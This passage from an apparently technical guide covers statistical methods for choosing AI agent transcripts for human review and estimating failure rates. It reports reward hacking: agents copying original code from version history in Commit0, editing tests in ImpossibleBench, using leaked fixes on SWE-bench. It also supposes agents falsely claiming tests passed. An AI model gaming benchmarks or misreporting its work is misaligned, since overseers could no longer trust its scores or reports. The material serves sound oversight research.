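Lawyers have a similar problem when they must hand over all the documents relevant to a case. One method for finding them, *continuous active learning* (CAL), starts with a few documents from a keyword search. A classifier trained on their labels ranks the collection. Reviewers then read and label the top-ranked documents, and the classifier is retrained with the new labels. The cycle continues until reviewers have found enough relevant documents.

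Cormack and Grossman (2014), in *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, simulated eight reviews using labels from earlier reviews. Between 0.25% and 3.92% of the documents were relevant. Continuous active learning (CAL) needed significantly less reviewing to reach any given recall than a classifier trained on random documents. It also generally did better than uncertainty sampling, which could match it only if the lawyers stopped training at the right moment. CAL found relevant documents quickly up to a recall of about 70%, then more slowly.

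A later version can start from a single relevant document or even from a description of the topic. Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, tested it on four topics in a collection of 723,537 documents:

| Topic | Relevant documents | Share of collection | Reviews to reach 75% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 2,454 | 0.34% | 2,200–2,400 |
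| Transactions under an accounting rule | 9,514 | 1.31% | 8,000–8,300 |
| Financial forecasts | 1,826 | 0.25% | 3,800–4,300 |
| Football and gambling | 8,850 | 1.22% | 8,000–8,200 |

A reviewer choosing documents at random would need to read about 543,000 to reach the same recall. On the first topic, about 80% of the documents reviewed up to that point were relevant. In other tests, the method sometimes found almost nothing beyond its starting document. Cormack and Grossman point out that a reviewer would quickly notice and could start again with another document.

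*Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) tested CAL in an Irish lawsuit. Ten barristers searched 169,000 documents with CAL and with a commercial tool. The plan was to stop when fewer than 5% of documents were relevant in three consecutive batches of 200. On the six requests for which the researchers measured recall, CAL reached 56% to 93% and the commercial tool reached 24% to 69%. Finding a relevant document with CAL cost, on average, 44% as much as with the commercial tool. But the tools differed in many ways, and Cormack and Grossman, who developed CAL, co-wrote the paper.

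These results show that high recall is possible for rare items, but 200 reviews would not have been enough to reach it here. Even if every review found a relevant document, finding 75% of the 2,454 documents would take 1,841 reviews. The developer is looking for only 100 failures, so 200 reviews could in principle find most of them, but the classifier would also have far fewer examples to learn from.

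### More of the same

A search with high yield can still have low recall. Cormack and Grossman describe an older study by Blair and Maron in which legal staff searched with keywords until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. About 80% of what they retrieved was relevant, but they had found only about 20% of the relevant documents on average.

A search that learns from known failures can go wrong in the same way. Suppose all the known failures are false claims about tests. A run in which the agent sent a forbidden email has little in common with them, so the classifier ranks it among the ordinary passes. Yield stays high until reviewers have worked through the 60 false claims, then drops. A developer who stops when it drops will miss the other 40 failures.

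*Multi-Faceted Recall of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) provides some evidence against this worry. In its simulations of legal review, CAL reached high recall on every facet of a topic, not only on the topic as a whole. However, facets of one topic probably share vocabulary, while agent failures may have nothing in common except being considered failures. A budget of 200 may also run out before the search has found all the failures of the most common kind.

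*Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery* (2022) proposes valuing each additional find of the same kind less to encourage variety, whereas active search usually values every find equally. For example, suppose the value of *k* failures of one kind is ln(1 + *k*). After nine false test claims, a tenth adds 0.10, while the first forbidden email adds 0.69. A transcript with a 20% chance of containing a forbidden email is then worth 0.14, while one with a 90% chance of containing another false test claim is worth 0.09. But the calculation needs a probability for each kind of failure, so it can't account for kinds that nobody has thought of.

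### Signals: rules for dialogue and tool calls

Another approach looks for signs of trouble that many kinds of failure could share. Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026), in *Signals*, use cheap rules that need neither known failures nor calls to a language model. Some of the rules apply to the dialogue:

- *Misalignment*: the user corrects the agent or rephrases a request.
- *Stagnation*: the agent gives nearly the same reply again, or the conversation drags on.
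- *Disengagement*: the user gives up or asks for a human.
- *Satisfaction*: the user thanks the agent or confirms that something worked.

Two other signals apply to tool calls. *Failure* marks a call that returns nothing useful, and *loop* marks repeated calls, such as the same search with slightly different inputs. The researchers included satisfaction because developers can also learn from good runs. A separate rule detects outages and rate limits, but the researchers didn't use it for selection because such problems reveal little about the agent's decisions. They combined the other signals into one score.

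The researchers tested the score on existing transcripts from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents help customers of an airline and a shop. They compared three ways of choosing 100 transcripts: at random, by a filter that required at least ten user messages, and by the combined score. Three experts read all 300 without knowing how each had been chosen. They labelled a transcript "informative" if it gave a developer enough evidence for at least one plausible idea for improving the agent. When the experts disagreed, the majority label was used.

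| Selection | Informative | 95% interval | Among failed runs | Among successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 54% | 44–64% | 76% of 37 | 41% of 63 |
| Length filter | 74% | 64–82% | 84% of 70 | 50% of 30 |
| Signals | 82% | 73–89% | 96% of 52 | 67% of 48 |

The signals clearly beat random selection, yielding 1.52 times as many informative transcripts for the same number reviewed. Their lead over the length filter could be due to chance (*p* = 0.232), so a developer could get much of the benefit by counting messages. The signals do seem better at finding problems in runs that succeeded, such as policy violations and inefficient tool use. If both samples had contained the same mix of failed and successful runs as the random sample, 78% of the transcripts chosen by signals would have been informative, compared with 63% for the length filter.

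The three experts often disagreed about which transcripts were informative. One called 57% of them informative and another 74%. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.48 (Gwet's AC1, where 1 is perfect agreement). A majority called 210 transcripts informative, but all three experts did so for only 130. On those 130, they mostly agreed about the main reason.

A language model simulated the customers in these conversations. Chen and colleagues note that simulated customers may show less disengagement and satisfaction than real ones, so the rules could work better or worse in practice. All three authors work for DigitalOcean, a cloud-computing company that could profit from tools for deployed agents.

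The experiment's biggest limitation as a test of finding rare failures is that informative transcripts were common. About 54% of randomly chosen transcripts were informative, so even a perfect method could have done only 1.85 times as well as random selection. The experiment therefore can't show how well the signals find failures that occur in 1% of runs. The signals will also miss a run in which the agent gives a fluent but wrong answer, the customer accepts it and every tool call works.

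### Hodoscope: comparing groups of runs

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) looks for actions that are much more common in one group of runs than in others. The groups can come from different models on the same tasks, or from one model on different versions of the tasks. This comparison can reveal forms of cheating that nobody has thought of, because an agent that has learned to cheat on a test may do things that other agents never do.

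The method works on single actions, such as one tool call, instead of whole transcripts:

1. A language model summarises each action and its likely purpose in two short lines, leaving out names that belong to a particular project. "Searched the codebase for a function definition" could then describe the same action in many projects.
2. An embedding model turns each summary into a vector, and a standard technique called t-SNE places the vectors on a two-dimensional map.
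3. For each group, the method estimates how densely its actions fill each part of the map. It then subtracts the average density of the other groups.
4. The method converts the difference into a weight from 0 to 1. Actions in areas where the group is over-represented get weights of at least 0.1, and the others get less.
5. It picks the action with the highest weight for review first. After that, it picks the one with the highest value of weight × distance to the nearest action already picked.

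Step 5 modifies the farthest-point rule used for k-center by multiplying each action's distance from the earlier picks by its weight. Suppose a strange but harmless action has a weight of 0.1 and a distance of 5, while an action typical of only this group has a weight of 0.9 and a distance of 1. Distance alone would select the first action, but the weighted distances are 0.5 and 0.9, so the method selects the second.

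Zhong and colleagues found a new problem in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code removed from a project. The project's version history still contained the original code, and some agents copied it. After the maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

The researchers also found known problems in two other sets of runs. In ImpossibleBench, agents can pass only by cheating, for instance by editing the tests. In an early evaluation of the iQuest coding model on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, the version history revealed the correct fixes. The researchers say they found the iQuest problem without knowing about it in advance, but two of them had helped create ImpossibleBench and knew what cheating looked like there. In each case, they needed less than ten minutes and read at most 12 actions.

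To measure the saving, they wrote strict rules for recognising clear misbehaviour and recorded the rank of the first action that matched. The table gives averages over ten runs, each on a random half of the actions:

| Ranking method | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | iQuest on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Density without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Hodoscope without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
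| Distance alone | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Hodoscope reached the first hit 6 to 23 times sooner than random selection. Comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, and summaries mattered most on the iQuest runs. Distance alone had a worse average rank than random selection in all three cases, although the paper's text reports this for only two. The ranks for distance alone varied a lot between runs, so chance may explain part of the gap, but the results still don't support choosing actions by distance alone.

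The saving in reading time was small because the misbehaviour was fairly common. It made up 17.3% of the target group's actions on Commit0, 1.1% on ImpossibleBench and 3.3% in the iQuest runs. Based on the published amounts of text, a reviewer selecting at random would have found a case after reading the equivalent of about 9% of an average transcript on Commit0, 2.4 transcripts on ImpossibleBench and 36% of a transcript in the iQuest runs.

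A program also recognised the hits, which a human reviewer might miss. Looking at the version history is normal for a programmer. When Zhong and colleagues showed such an action to Claude Opus 4.6, it labelled the action routine until they explained the exploit. A reviewer who reads one action without context could make the same mistake. Many similar actions from one group, and few from the others, may be a better clue than any single action.

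Finding one case early doesn't imply high recall. The first 20 actions Hodoscope selected on ImpossibleBench contained 1.2 cases on average, compared with 0.2 for random selection. That is six times as many, but less than 1% of the roughly 150 cases in each half of the data. The corresponding figures were 5.6 and 3.3 on Commit0, and 1.3 and 0.7 in the iQuest runs. Hodoscope is designed to move to other areas of the map after each pick, so a developer who wants the remaining cases would do better to switch to searching around the first one.

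Developers can also show the discovered cases to a language model that checks every run. Zhong and colleagues added six examples to the instructions of four models that looked for cheating. The examples helped two weaker models but harmed the strongest. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs, GPT-5.4-mini caught 58% of cheating runs with the examples, down from 86% without them. The examples may have made it less likely to flag other forms of cheating, so a developer should test the new instructions before relying on them.

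Hodoscope can miss failures that are equally common in all groups, because their densities cancel out when the groups are compared. If every model misreads the same date format, comparing models won't reveal the error. The method may also miss a failure that occurs in a single run, since one action doesn't form a visible cluster, and such failures can be the most serious. Many differences between groups are harmless, such as a preference for a different debugging tool.

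The method is affordable for a large pool. Zhong and colleagues paid about $35 to process 11,855 actions. At that rate, processing the developer's 10,000 transcripts would cost about $1,060 if each contains 36 actions. Cheaper models gave similar first-hit ranks.

### Why part of each batch should be random

Every targeted method misses some failures. Classifiers miss failures unlike the known ones, dialogue rules miss fluent mistakes, and group comparisons miss problems that all groups share. *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) therefore advises developers to include some random transcripts in every batch. It suggests exploring broadly at first and relying more on specific signals as the developer learns which ones work.

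Reviewing some transcripts at random gives every transcript a small chance of review. If 40 of the 200 reviews are random, they have a 70% chance of including at least one example of a failure that affects 3% of runs, a 33% chance if it affects 1%, and only a 4% chance if it affects 0.1%. If 20% of targeted reviews find a known type of failure, 40 more targeted reviews would find about eight, while 40 random reviews would find less than one example, on average, of a failure that affects 1% of runs. The random reviews may still be worthwhile, because engineers can learn more from one new kind of failure than from eight more examples of an old one.

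The Irish lawsuit provides some evidence against random picks. The commercial tool filled 70% of each batch with top-ranked documents, 20% with documents from the middle of the ranking and 10% with random ones. O'Halloran and colleagues partly blame the last two groups for its poor results. However, using 30% of a batch for these documents can directly reduce yield by at most 30%, and the tool's yield was 34% to 75% below CAL's on the six requests with measured recall. Other differences between the tools must also have mattered, unless the mid-ranked and random documents made the classifier worse.

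The lawyers also had a narrower aim than developers looking for failures, who want surprises. A legal request describes what the lawyers are looking for, so a surprising document outside that description has no value to them. O'Halloran and colleagues also argue that, if a collection contains many similar irrelevant documents, reviewers may keep seeing them in random picks. The same could happen with agent runs, since one task may have 50 near-identical transcripts. Spreading the random picks across tasks, as in pivotal sampling, reduces this repetition.

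The developer should draw the random share from the whole unreviewed pool, including transcripts that no rule has flagged, and record which reviews were random. The developer can then also use those reviews to estimate how many failures the search has missed.

### What developers report

Anthropic's policy experts read transcripts from multi-turn safety tests of Claude Opus 4.7 to identify strengths and weaknesses, according to a copy of the company's Transparency Hub. The conclusions they can draw depend on how they chose the transcripts. If they read only the conversations with the worst scores, for example, they can describe how the model fails but not how often.

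Sometimes it is better to review the environment than the transcript. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described how the company had paused training for several weeks in higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. The company added a classifier to monitor those environments and resumed most of the training, but kept some high-risk environments paused until people could review them. A flaw in an environment can affect every run in it, as the version history did in Commit0, so fixing one environment may prevent thousands of failures.

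Flagging a transcript is useful only if the flag reaches a reviewer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use had switched off blocking and logging on Anthropic's human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access, and the problem lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. The system did not record flagged conversations or send them for review. A developer can check for this gap by regularly inserting a few transcripts that should trigger a flag and confirming that reviewers receive them.

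## Estimating failure rates from selected reviews

A good search leaves the developer with an unrepresentative sample. Suppose a classifier marks 1,000 of the 10,000 transcripts as suspicious. Reviewers read 100 random transcripts from the suspicious group and 100 from the rest:

| Group | Transcripts | Reviewed | Failures found | Rate among reviews | Estimated failures in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
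| Suspicious | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 200 |
| Rest | 9,000 | 100 | 1 | 1% | 90 |
| Both | 10,000 | 200 | 21 | 10.5% | 290 |

Averaging all 200 labels gives a failure rate of 10.5%. This is far too high, because suspicious transcripts make up half of the reviews but only a tenth of the pool. The developer should instead weight each group's rate by the group's share of the pool:

0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.9%

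### Dividing reviews between groups

Statisticians call this a *stratified* estimate. If group *h* holds a share *W*_h of the pool, fails at a rate *p*_h and gets *n*_h reviews, then

variance = Σ *W*_h² × *p*_h(1 − *p*_h) ÷ *n*_h

The suspicious group contributes 0.1² × 0.16 ÷ 100 = 0.000016 to the variance, and the rest contribute 0.9² × 0.0099 ÷ 100 = 0.000080. The standard error is the square root of the sum, or 0.98 percentage points. Reviewing 200 random transcripts from the same pool would give a standard error of 1.19 points. The stratified design is as precise as about 293 random reviews, a label efficiency of about 1.5×. Both standard errors assume independent transcripts, and repeated runs of the same task would increase them through the design effect.

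An equal split isn't the best one. One more review in a group reduces the variance by about *W*²*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*², which is five times as much in the rest as in the suspicious group. The developer should move reviews to the rest until both reductions are equal, which happens when

*n*_h is proportional to *W*_h × √(*p*_h(1 − *p*_h))

This gives about 62 suspicious transcripts and 138 others, with a standard error of 0.92 points. Most reviews go to transcripts that look fine, whereas a search would concentrate on the suspicious ones. If reading times differ between the groups, the developer should also divide each group's value by the square root of its reading time.

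The rule depends on failure rates that the developer doesn't know yet. A first sample of 20 transcripts from the rest has an 82% chance of containing no failures, in which case the rule would assign that group no more reviews. The developer can avoid this by assuming a rate of at least 1% in every group. Splitting reviews in proportion to group size, 20 and 180, can be done without guessing the rates, but gives a standard error of 1.12 points.

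### Weighting by the chance of review

A more general method, *inverse-probability weighting*, gives every transcript its own chance of review, π, and counts each failure found as 1/π failures. Suspicious transcripts had a 10% chance of review, so each of the 20 failures found among them counts as 10. The others had a 1 in 90 chance, so the single failure found among them counts as 90. The total is 20 × 10 + 90 = 290, or 2.9% of the pool, as before. The estimate is correct on average because a failure with chance π is found in a share π of possible samples and counts as 1/π each time, so it adds an average of 1 to the total.

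The method doesn't work if some transcripts have no chance of review. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) show in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* that the estimate then leaves out those transcripts' contribution. If the developer never sends out the 500 longest transcripts and 100 of them fail, the estimate is one percentage point too low on average. To avoid this, Farquhar and colleagues suggest sampling transcripts by score instead of taking the highest-scoring ones, or choosing at random with some small probability and by score otherwise.

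Very small chances of review inflate the variance. Suppose one failing transcript has a 1 in 10,000 chance of review. Reviewers almost never read it, and leaving it out lowers the estimate by only 0.01 percentage points. But if they read it, it counts as 10,000 failures and pushes the estimated rate above 100%. This transcript alone adds a standard error of 1 percentage point, about as much as the entire equal-split design.

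Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, prevent this by mixing the score-based selection chances with uniform ones. With an equal mix and 200 reviews, every transcript has at least a 1% chance of being reviewed, so no label gets a weight above 100.

For pass/fail labels, the variance depends on the sum of *p*/π over the pool, where *p* is a transcript's predicted probability of failure and π is its chance of review. This sum is smallest when π is proportional to √*p*. In the example, reviewers would then get about 66 suspicious transcripts and 134 others, and the standard error would be 0.93 points. Making π proportional to *p* has no benefit over random review, even if the predictions are accurate. In the example, reviewers would get about 138 suspicious transcripts and 62 others, and the standard error would be 1.19 points either way.

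### Active testing

The developer may want to update these chances after every label. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues do this in *Active Testing* (2021) to estimate a fixed model's average loss on a test set. For agent transcripts, the loss could be 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass.

Items leave the pool once they are labelled, so ordinary inverse-probability weights give a biased estimate of the failure rate. Suppose the pool has one failure and one pass, and reviewers read both in random order. The first item has a 1/2 chance of being drawn, and the second has a chance of 1 because it is the only one left. Weighting each label by 1 ÷ (original pool size × chance) gives the first label a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 1/2. Averaging the weighted labels gives a failure rate of 50% if the failure comes first and 25% if it comes second. The average estimate is therefore 37.5%, but the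 true rate is 50%.

Farquhar and colleagues derived corrected weights. For the label at position *m* out of *M*, from a pool of *N* items, the weight is

*v*_m = 1 + (*N* − *M*) ÷ (*N* − *m*) × [1 ÷ ((*N* − *m* + 1) × *q*_m) − 1]

Here *q*_m is the chance of drawing this item at that step. The estimate is the average of weight × loss. With 10,000 transcripts and 200 reviews, the first item drawn gets a weight of 0.22 if its chance of being drawn was five times the uniform chance, and 4.92 if it was one fifth of the uniform chance. All weights are 1 if every draw is uniform or if reviewers label the whole pool.

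Active testing, a method from Kossen and colleagues, draws items in proportion to their expected loss, as predicted by a second model. This works well when losses vary widely and a few confident mistakes make up much of the total. If the true losses were known, a single draw would give the exact average, because the weight would cancel the differences between items. In their experiments, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and about half as many on CIFAR-100.

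They report similar savings for accuracy, even though each prediction is either right or wrong and drawing in proportion to accurate probabilities shouldn't help in that case. They also gave every image a minimum chance of being drawn, which may have moved the draws closer to the square-root rule.

Scores that work for choosing training data can fail when estimating failure rates. Information gain did worse than entropy because it avoids ambiguous items, which still count towards the error rate. For one network trained on only 250 images, selecting by the network's own entropy did worse than random sampling. Kossen and colleagues suggest that the network's uncertainty estimates were poor. Scores from a random forest, a different kind of classifier, selected better test images because the forest made different mistakes from the network.

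*Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) proposes using a second model's predictions to estimate the loss, instead of weighting the labels. The developer can then choose items by a fixed ranking, but an inaccurate second model can bias the estimate.

The benefit of active testing is less clear on text. *Select, Label, Evaluate* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2026) tests several methods on 18 language datasets and reports that they need up to 95% fewer labels to give estimates within 1% of the full test set's result. But all the methods it plots, including random sampling, performed about equally well. Labelling a random 1,000 of the 25,000 film reviews in one dataset uses 96% fewer labels than labelling them all. If the tested model is right 95% of the time, the accuracy estimate from that sample has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points.

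Purificato and colleagues reject the corrected weights because they calculate that the weights give a perfect model an accuracy of 1.72. However, their calculation uses a chance of 1/*N* for every draw, even though fewer items remain each time. With the correct uniform chance, which is 1 divided by the number of items remaining, every weight is 1 and so is the accuracy.

### Adding a model's guesses

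A language model can grade every transcript cheaply, and human labels can then correct its estimated failure rate. In *prediction-powered inference*, the human labels come from a random sample. Suppose the model marks 300 of the 10,000 transcripts as failures, or 3.0%. In 200 random reviews, people find two failures that it missed and one false alarm. The correction is (2 − 1) ÷ 200, or 0.5 percentage points, which raises the estimate to 3.5%.

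Active inference chooses the sample as well:

1. The grader gives a verdict *f* on every transcript and estimates how likely that verdict is to be wrong.
2. The developer gives each transcript a chance of review π that rises with its expected error. The chances add up to the budget.
3. The developer mixes in some uniform probability and draws the sample.
4. Reviewers return labels *y*, and the developer calculates

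estimate = average over the pool of [*f* + (*y* − *f*) ÷ π if reviewed, or *f* if not]

Zrnic and Candès show that the variance is

(1 ÷ *N*) × [variance of *y* + average of (*y* − *f*)² × (1 ÷ π − 1)]

The best π is proportional to the square root of the expected squared error. If *f* were each group's failure rate, this would give the same allocation rule as the stratified estimate.

To compare the methods, suppose 60 of the grader's 300 flags are false alarms and it misses 50 failures, so the true rate is 2.9%:

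| Method with 200 reviews | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Random reviews, no grader | 1.19 points |
| Grader and random reviews | 0.75 points |
| Grader and reviews chosen by expected error | 0.60 points |
| Two groups by grader verdict, best allocation | 0.58 points |

The last method uses the grader only to divide the pool, then assigns about 29 reviews to flagged transcripts and 171 to the others. Stratification is therefore enough with a simple pass/fail grader. Active inference is more useful if the grader's confidence varies a lot within each group or the labels are scores.

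The grader must also be very accurate when failures are rare. If it were wrong on 3.3% of transcripts, combining its verdicts with random reviews would give a standard error of 1.28 points, which is larger than the error without a grader. Giving its verdicts less weight in the estimate would reduce this problem.

### How many labels this saves

Zrnic and Candès tested active inference on survey answers, census records and protein data. They measured how many labels it saved for the same width of confidence interval:

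| Quantity | Saved against random labels without a model | Saved against random labels with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Biden's messaging | Over 85% | About 25% |
| Approval of Trump's messaging | Over 70% | About 25% |
| Link between age and income | About 80% | Over 60% |
| Link between two protein properties | Over 75% | 20–25% |

If random labelling needs 1,000 answers to estimate Biden's approval, random labelling with a model needs about 200, and active inference, which also chooses whom to ask, needs about 150. Most of the saving therefore comes from the model's guesses. The counts for the two methods that use a model exclude the answers used to train it, which were half of the survey.

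Active selection could do worse than random selection when both used a model trained on only ten answers. Retraining the model after every 100 new answers solved this and saved 30% to 35% compared with random selection.

For yes/no answers, the chance of review before mixing is proportional to the estimated probability of error. If these probabilities were accurate, selection without mixing would again be no better than random. Mixing in uniform selection helps by bringing the chances closer to the square-root rule. In the grader example, a half-and-half mix gives a standard error of 0.62 points, close to the best value of 0.60.

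Later work tries to make the method less sensitive to bad uncertainty estimates. According to *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025), such estimates can lead to noisy results and wide confidence intervals. In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) learn a smooth rule for converting uncertainty into the probability of review, choosing the rule with the lowest variance. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) combines model predictions with active testing.

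### Paying for the grader

Grading every transcript isn't always worth the cost. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, calculate how much to spend on a cheap rater and how much on an expensive one. If people review a random share of the graded items, the best share is

√[(grader cost ÷ human cost) × grader error ÷ (variance of human labels − grader error)]

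Grader error here means the average squared difference from the human label. If one verdict from the grader that errs on 1.1% of transcripts costs a hundredth as much as a human review, it is best to have people review about 8% of the graded transcripts. With money for 200 human reviews, the developer would do best to grade about 2,220 random transcripts and have people review 178 of them, which gives a standard error of 0.83 percentage points. Grading all 10,000 would leave money for only 100 human reviews and raise the standard error to 1.06 points.

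Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 in chatbot comparisons. To reach a typical error of 5 percentage points, their active method needed about 40% of the budget required when using the expensive rater alone. That rater was another language model, so the result doesn't show how much human work the method would save. On this task and on a question-answering task with human labels, choosing items by uncertainty was only slightly better than reviewing a fixed random share. The estimated uncertainty varied little between items and often predicted the grader's errors poorly.

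The method also needs information about the grader's errors before it can set each item's chance of being selected for review. One version gets this information by having the expensive rater label the first 200 items, which would use the developer's whole budget. Settings from earlier comparisons of other models worked better, so the method is more practical for a developer who repeats the same evaluation on each new model.

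### Choosing items to compare systems

A developer who only wants to rank several systems doesn't need an unbiased failure rate for each. Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025), in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, study how to choose texts for people to judge when comparing translation or summarization systems. Most of their methods use an automatic metric that scores every system's output. The table shows how many texts each method needed, as a share of the random sample that gave an equally accurate ranking:

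| Texts chosen | Translation | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Metric ranks systems as it does on the whole set | 71% | 71% |
| Outputs differ most | 77% | 89% |
| Metric scores differ most | 81% | 83% |
| Lowest average metric score | 85% | 74% |

The best method has an efficiency of about 1.4×. The savings depend on the metric, and metrics that only count matching words or characters gave no benefit over random selection. Zouhar and colleagues advise against choosing texts with the lowest average score, because these tend to take longer to judge and can unfairly disadvantage a system whose outputs helped to select them.

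For agents, the developer could review tasks on which automatic scores differ between checkpoints. The resulting labels could help rank the checkpoints, but they couldn't show how often any of them fails, because selecting tasks by a fixed ranking gives most of them no chance of review.

### When a search can stop

Suppose reviewers have read 100 of 10,000 transcripts in a search for failures and no longer find any. They then read 100 random transcripts from the remaining 9,900, and all of them pass. At 95% confidence, the failure rate among those 9,900 could still be as high as about 3% (0.9705¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), or about 290 transcripts. If the search found 30 failures, its recall could be as low as 9%.

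As a rule of thumb, *n* random reviews without a failure give an upper limit of 3/*n* on the failure rate, so a limit of 1% requires about 300 reviews. To show that no more than about ten of the 9,900 fail, reviewers would need to read about 2,600. The limit also holds only if reviewers notice every failure. If they overlook one in five, the limit after 100 reviews without a recorded failure is 3.7% instead of 3%.

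The usual standard error does not reflect this uncertainty. In the two-group example, suppose reviewers had found no failures among the 100 unsuspicious transcripts. The estimate would be 2.0% with a standard error of only 0.4 points, because the formula treats that group's rate as exactly zero. But if 3% of that group failed, the pool's rate would be 4.7%.

Repeated checks make a developer more likely to stop reviewing too early. If 3% of the remaining transcripts fail, a check of 100 has about a 5% chance of finding no failures. A developer who makes up to five such checks and stops at the first clean one has a 22% chance of stopping too early. Planning for five checks and using 99% confidence for each keeps the total risk to about 5%, but raises the upper limit on the failure rate after a clean check from about 3% to 4.5%.

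Purificato and colleagues propose stopping when the weighted and unweighted estimates differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.01. On the film reviews, one of their methods stopped after 50 labels. If the tested model is right 95% of the time, an accuracy estimate from 50 random labels has a standard error of 3.1 percentage points. The weighted and unweighted estimates use the same labels, so they can agree closely and both be wrong. With uniform draws and correct weights, the two estimates are always identical, so the rule would stop after the first label.

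### Using the weights in training

The developer can apply the same weights when training a classifier, so that each label counts according to how many transcripts it represents. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with linear regression and with small neural networks that classified images.

Weighting helped the linear regression. The data followed a curve, so no straight line could fit all of it, and active selection had chosen too many unusual points. Fitting those points without weights pulled the line away from typical ones. Weighting brought it close to the line that all the labels would have given.

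For the neural networks, weighting made no difference or slightly reduced performance, even though it gave a more accurate estimate of the average loss. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to two opposite errors. Active selection favours hard items, which makes the average loss look too high, while a flexible network overfits its training labels, which makes the loss look too low. These errors partly cancel, but weighting removes only the first.

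Weights also reduce the effective amount of training data. In the two-group example, labels have weights of 10 and 90, so the 200 labels are equivalent to about 122 equally weighted ones. Weighting is more likely to help a simple classifier with few features than a large reward model. A classifier on embeddings with hundreds of dimensions can also overfit 200 labels, so the developer should compare the weighted and unweighted versions on a random test set.
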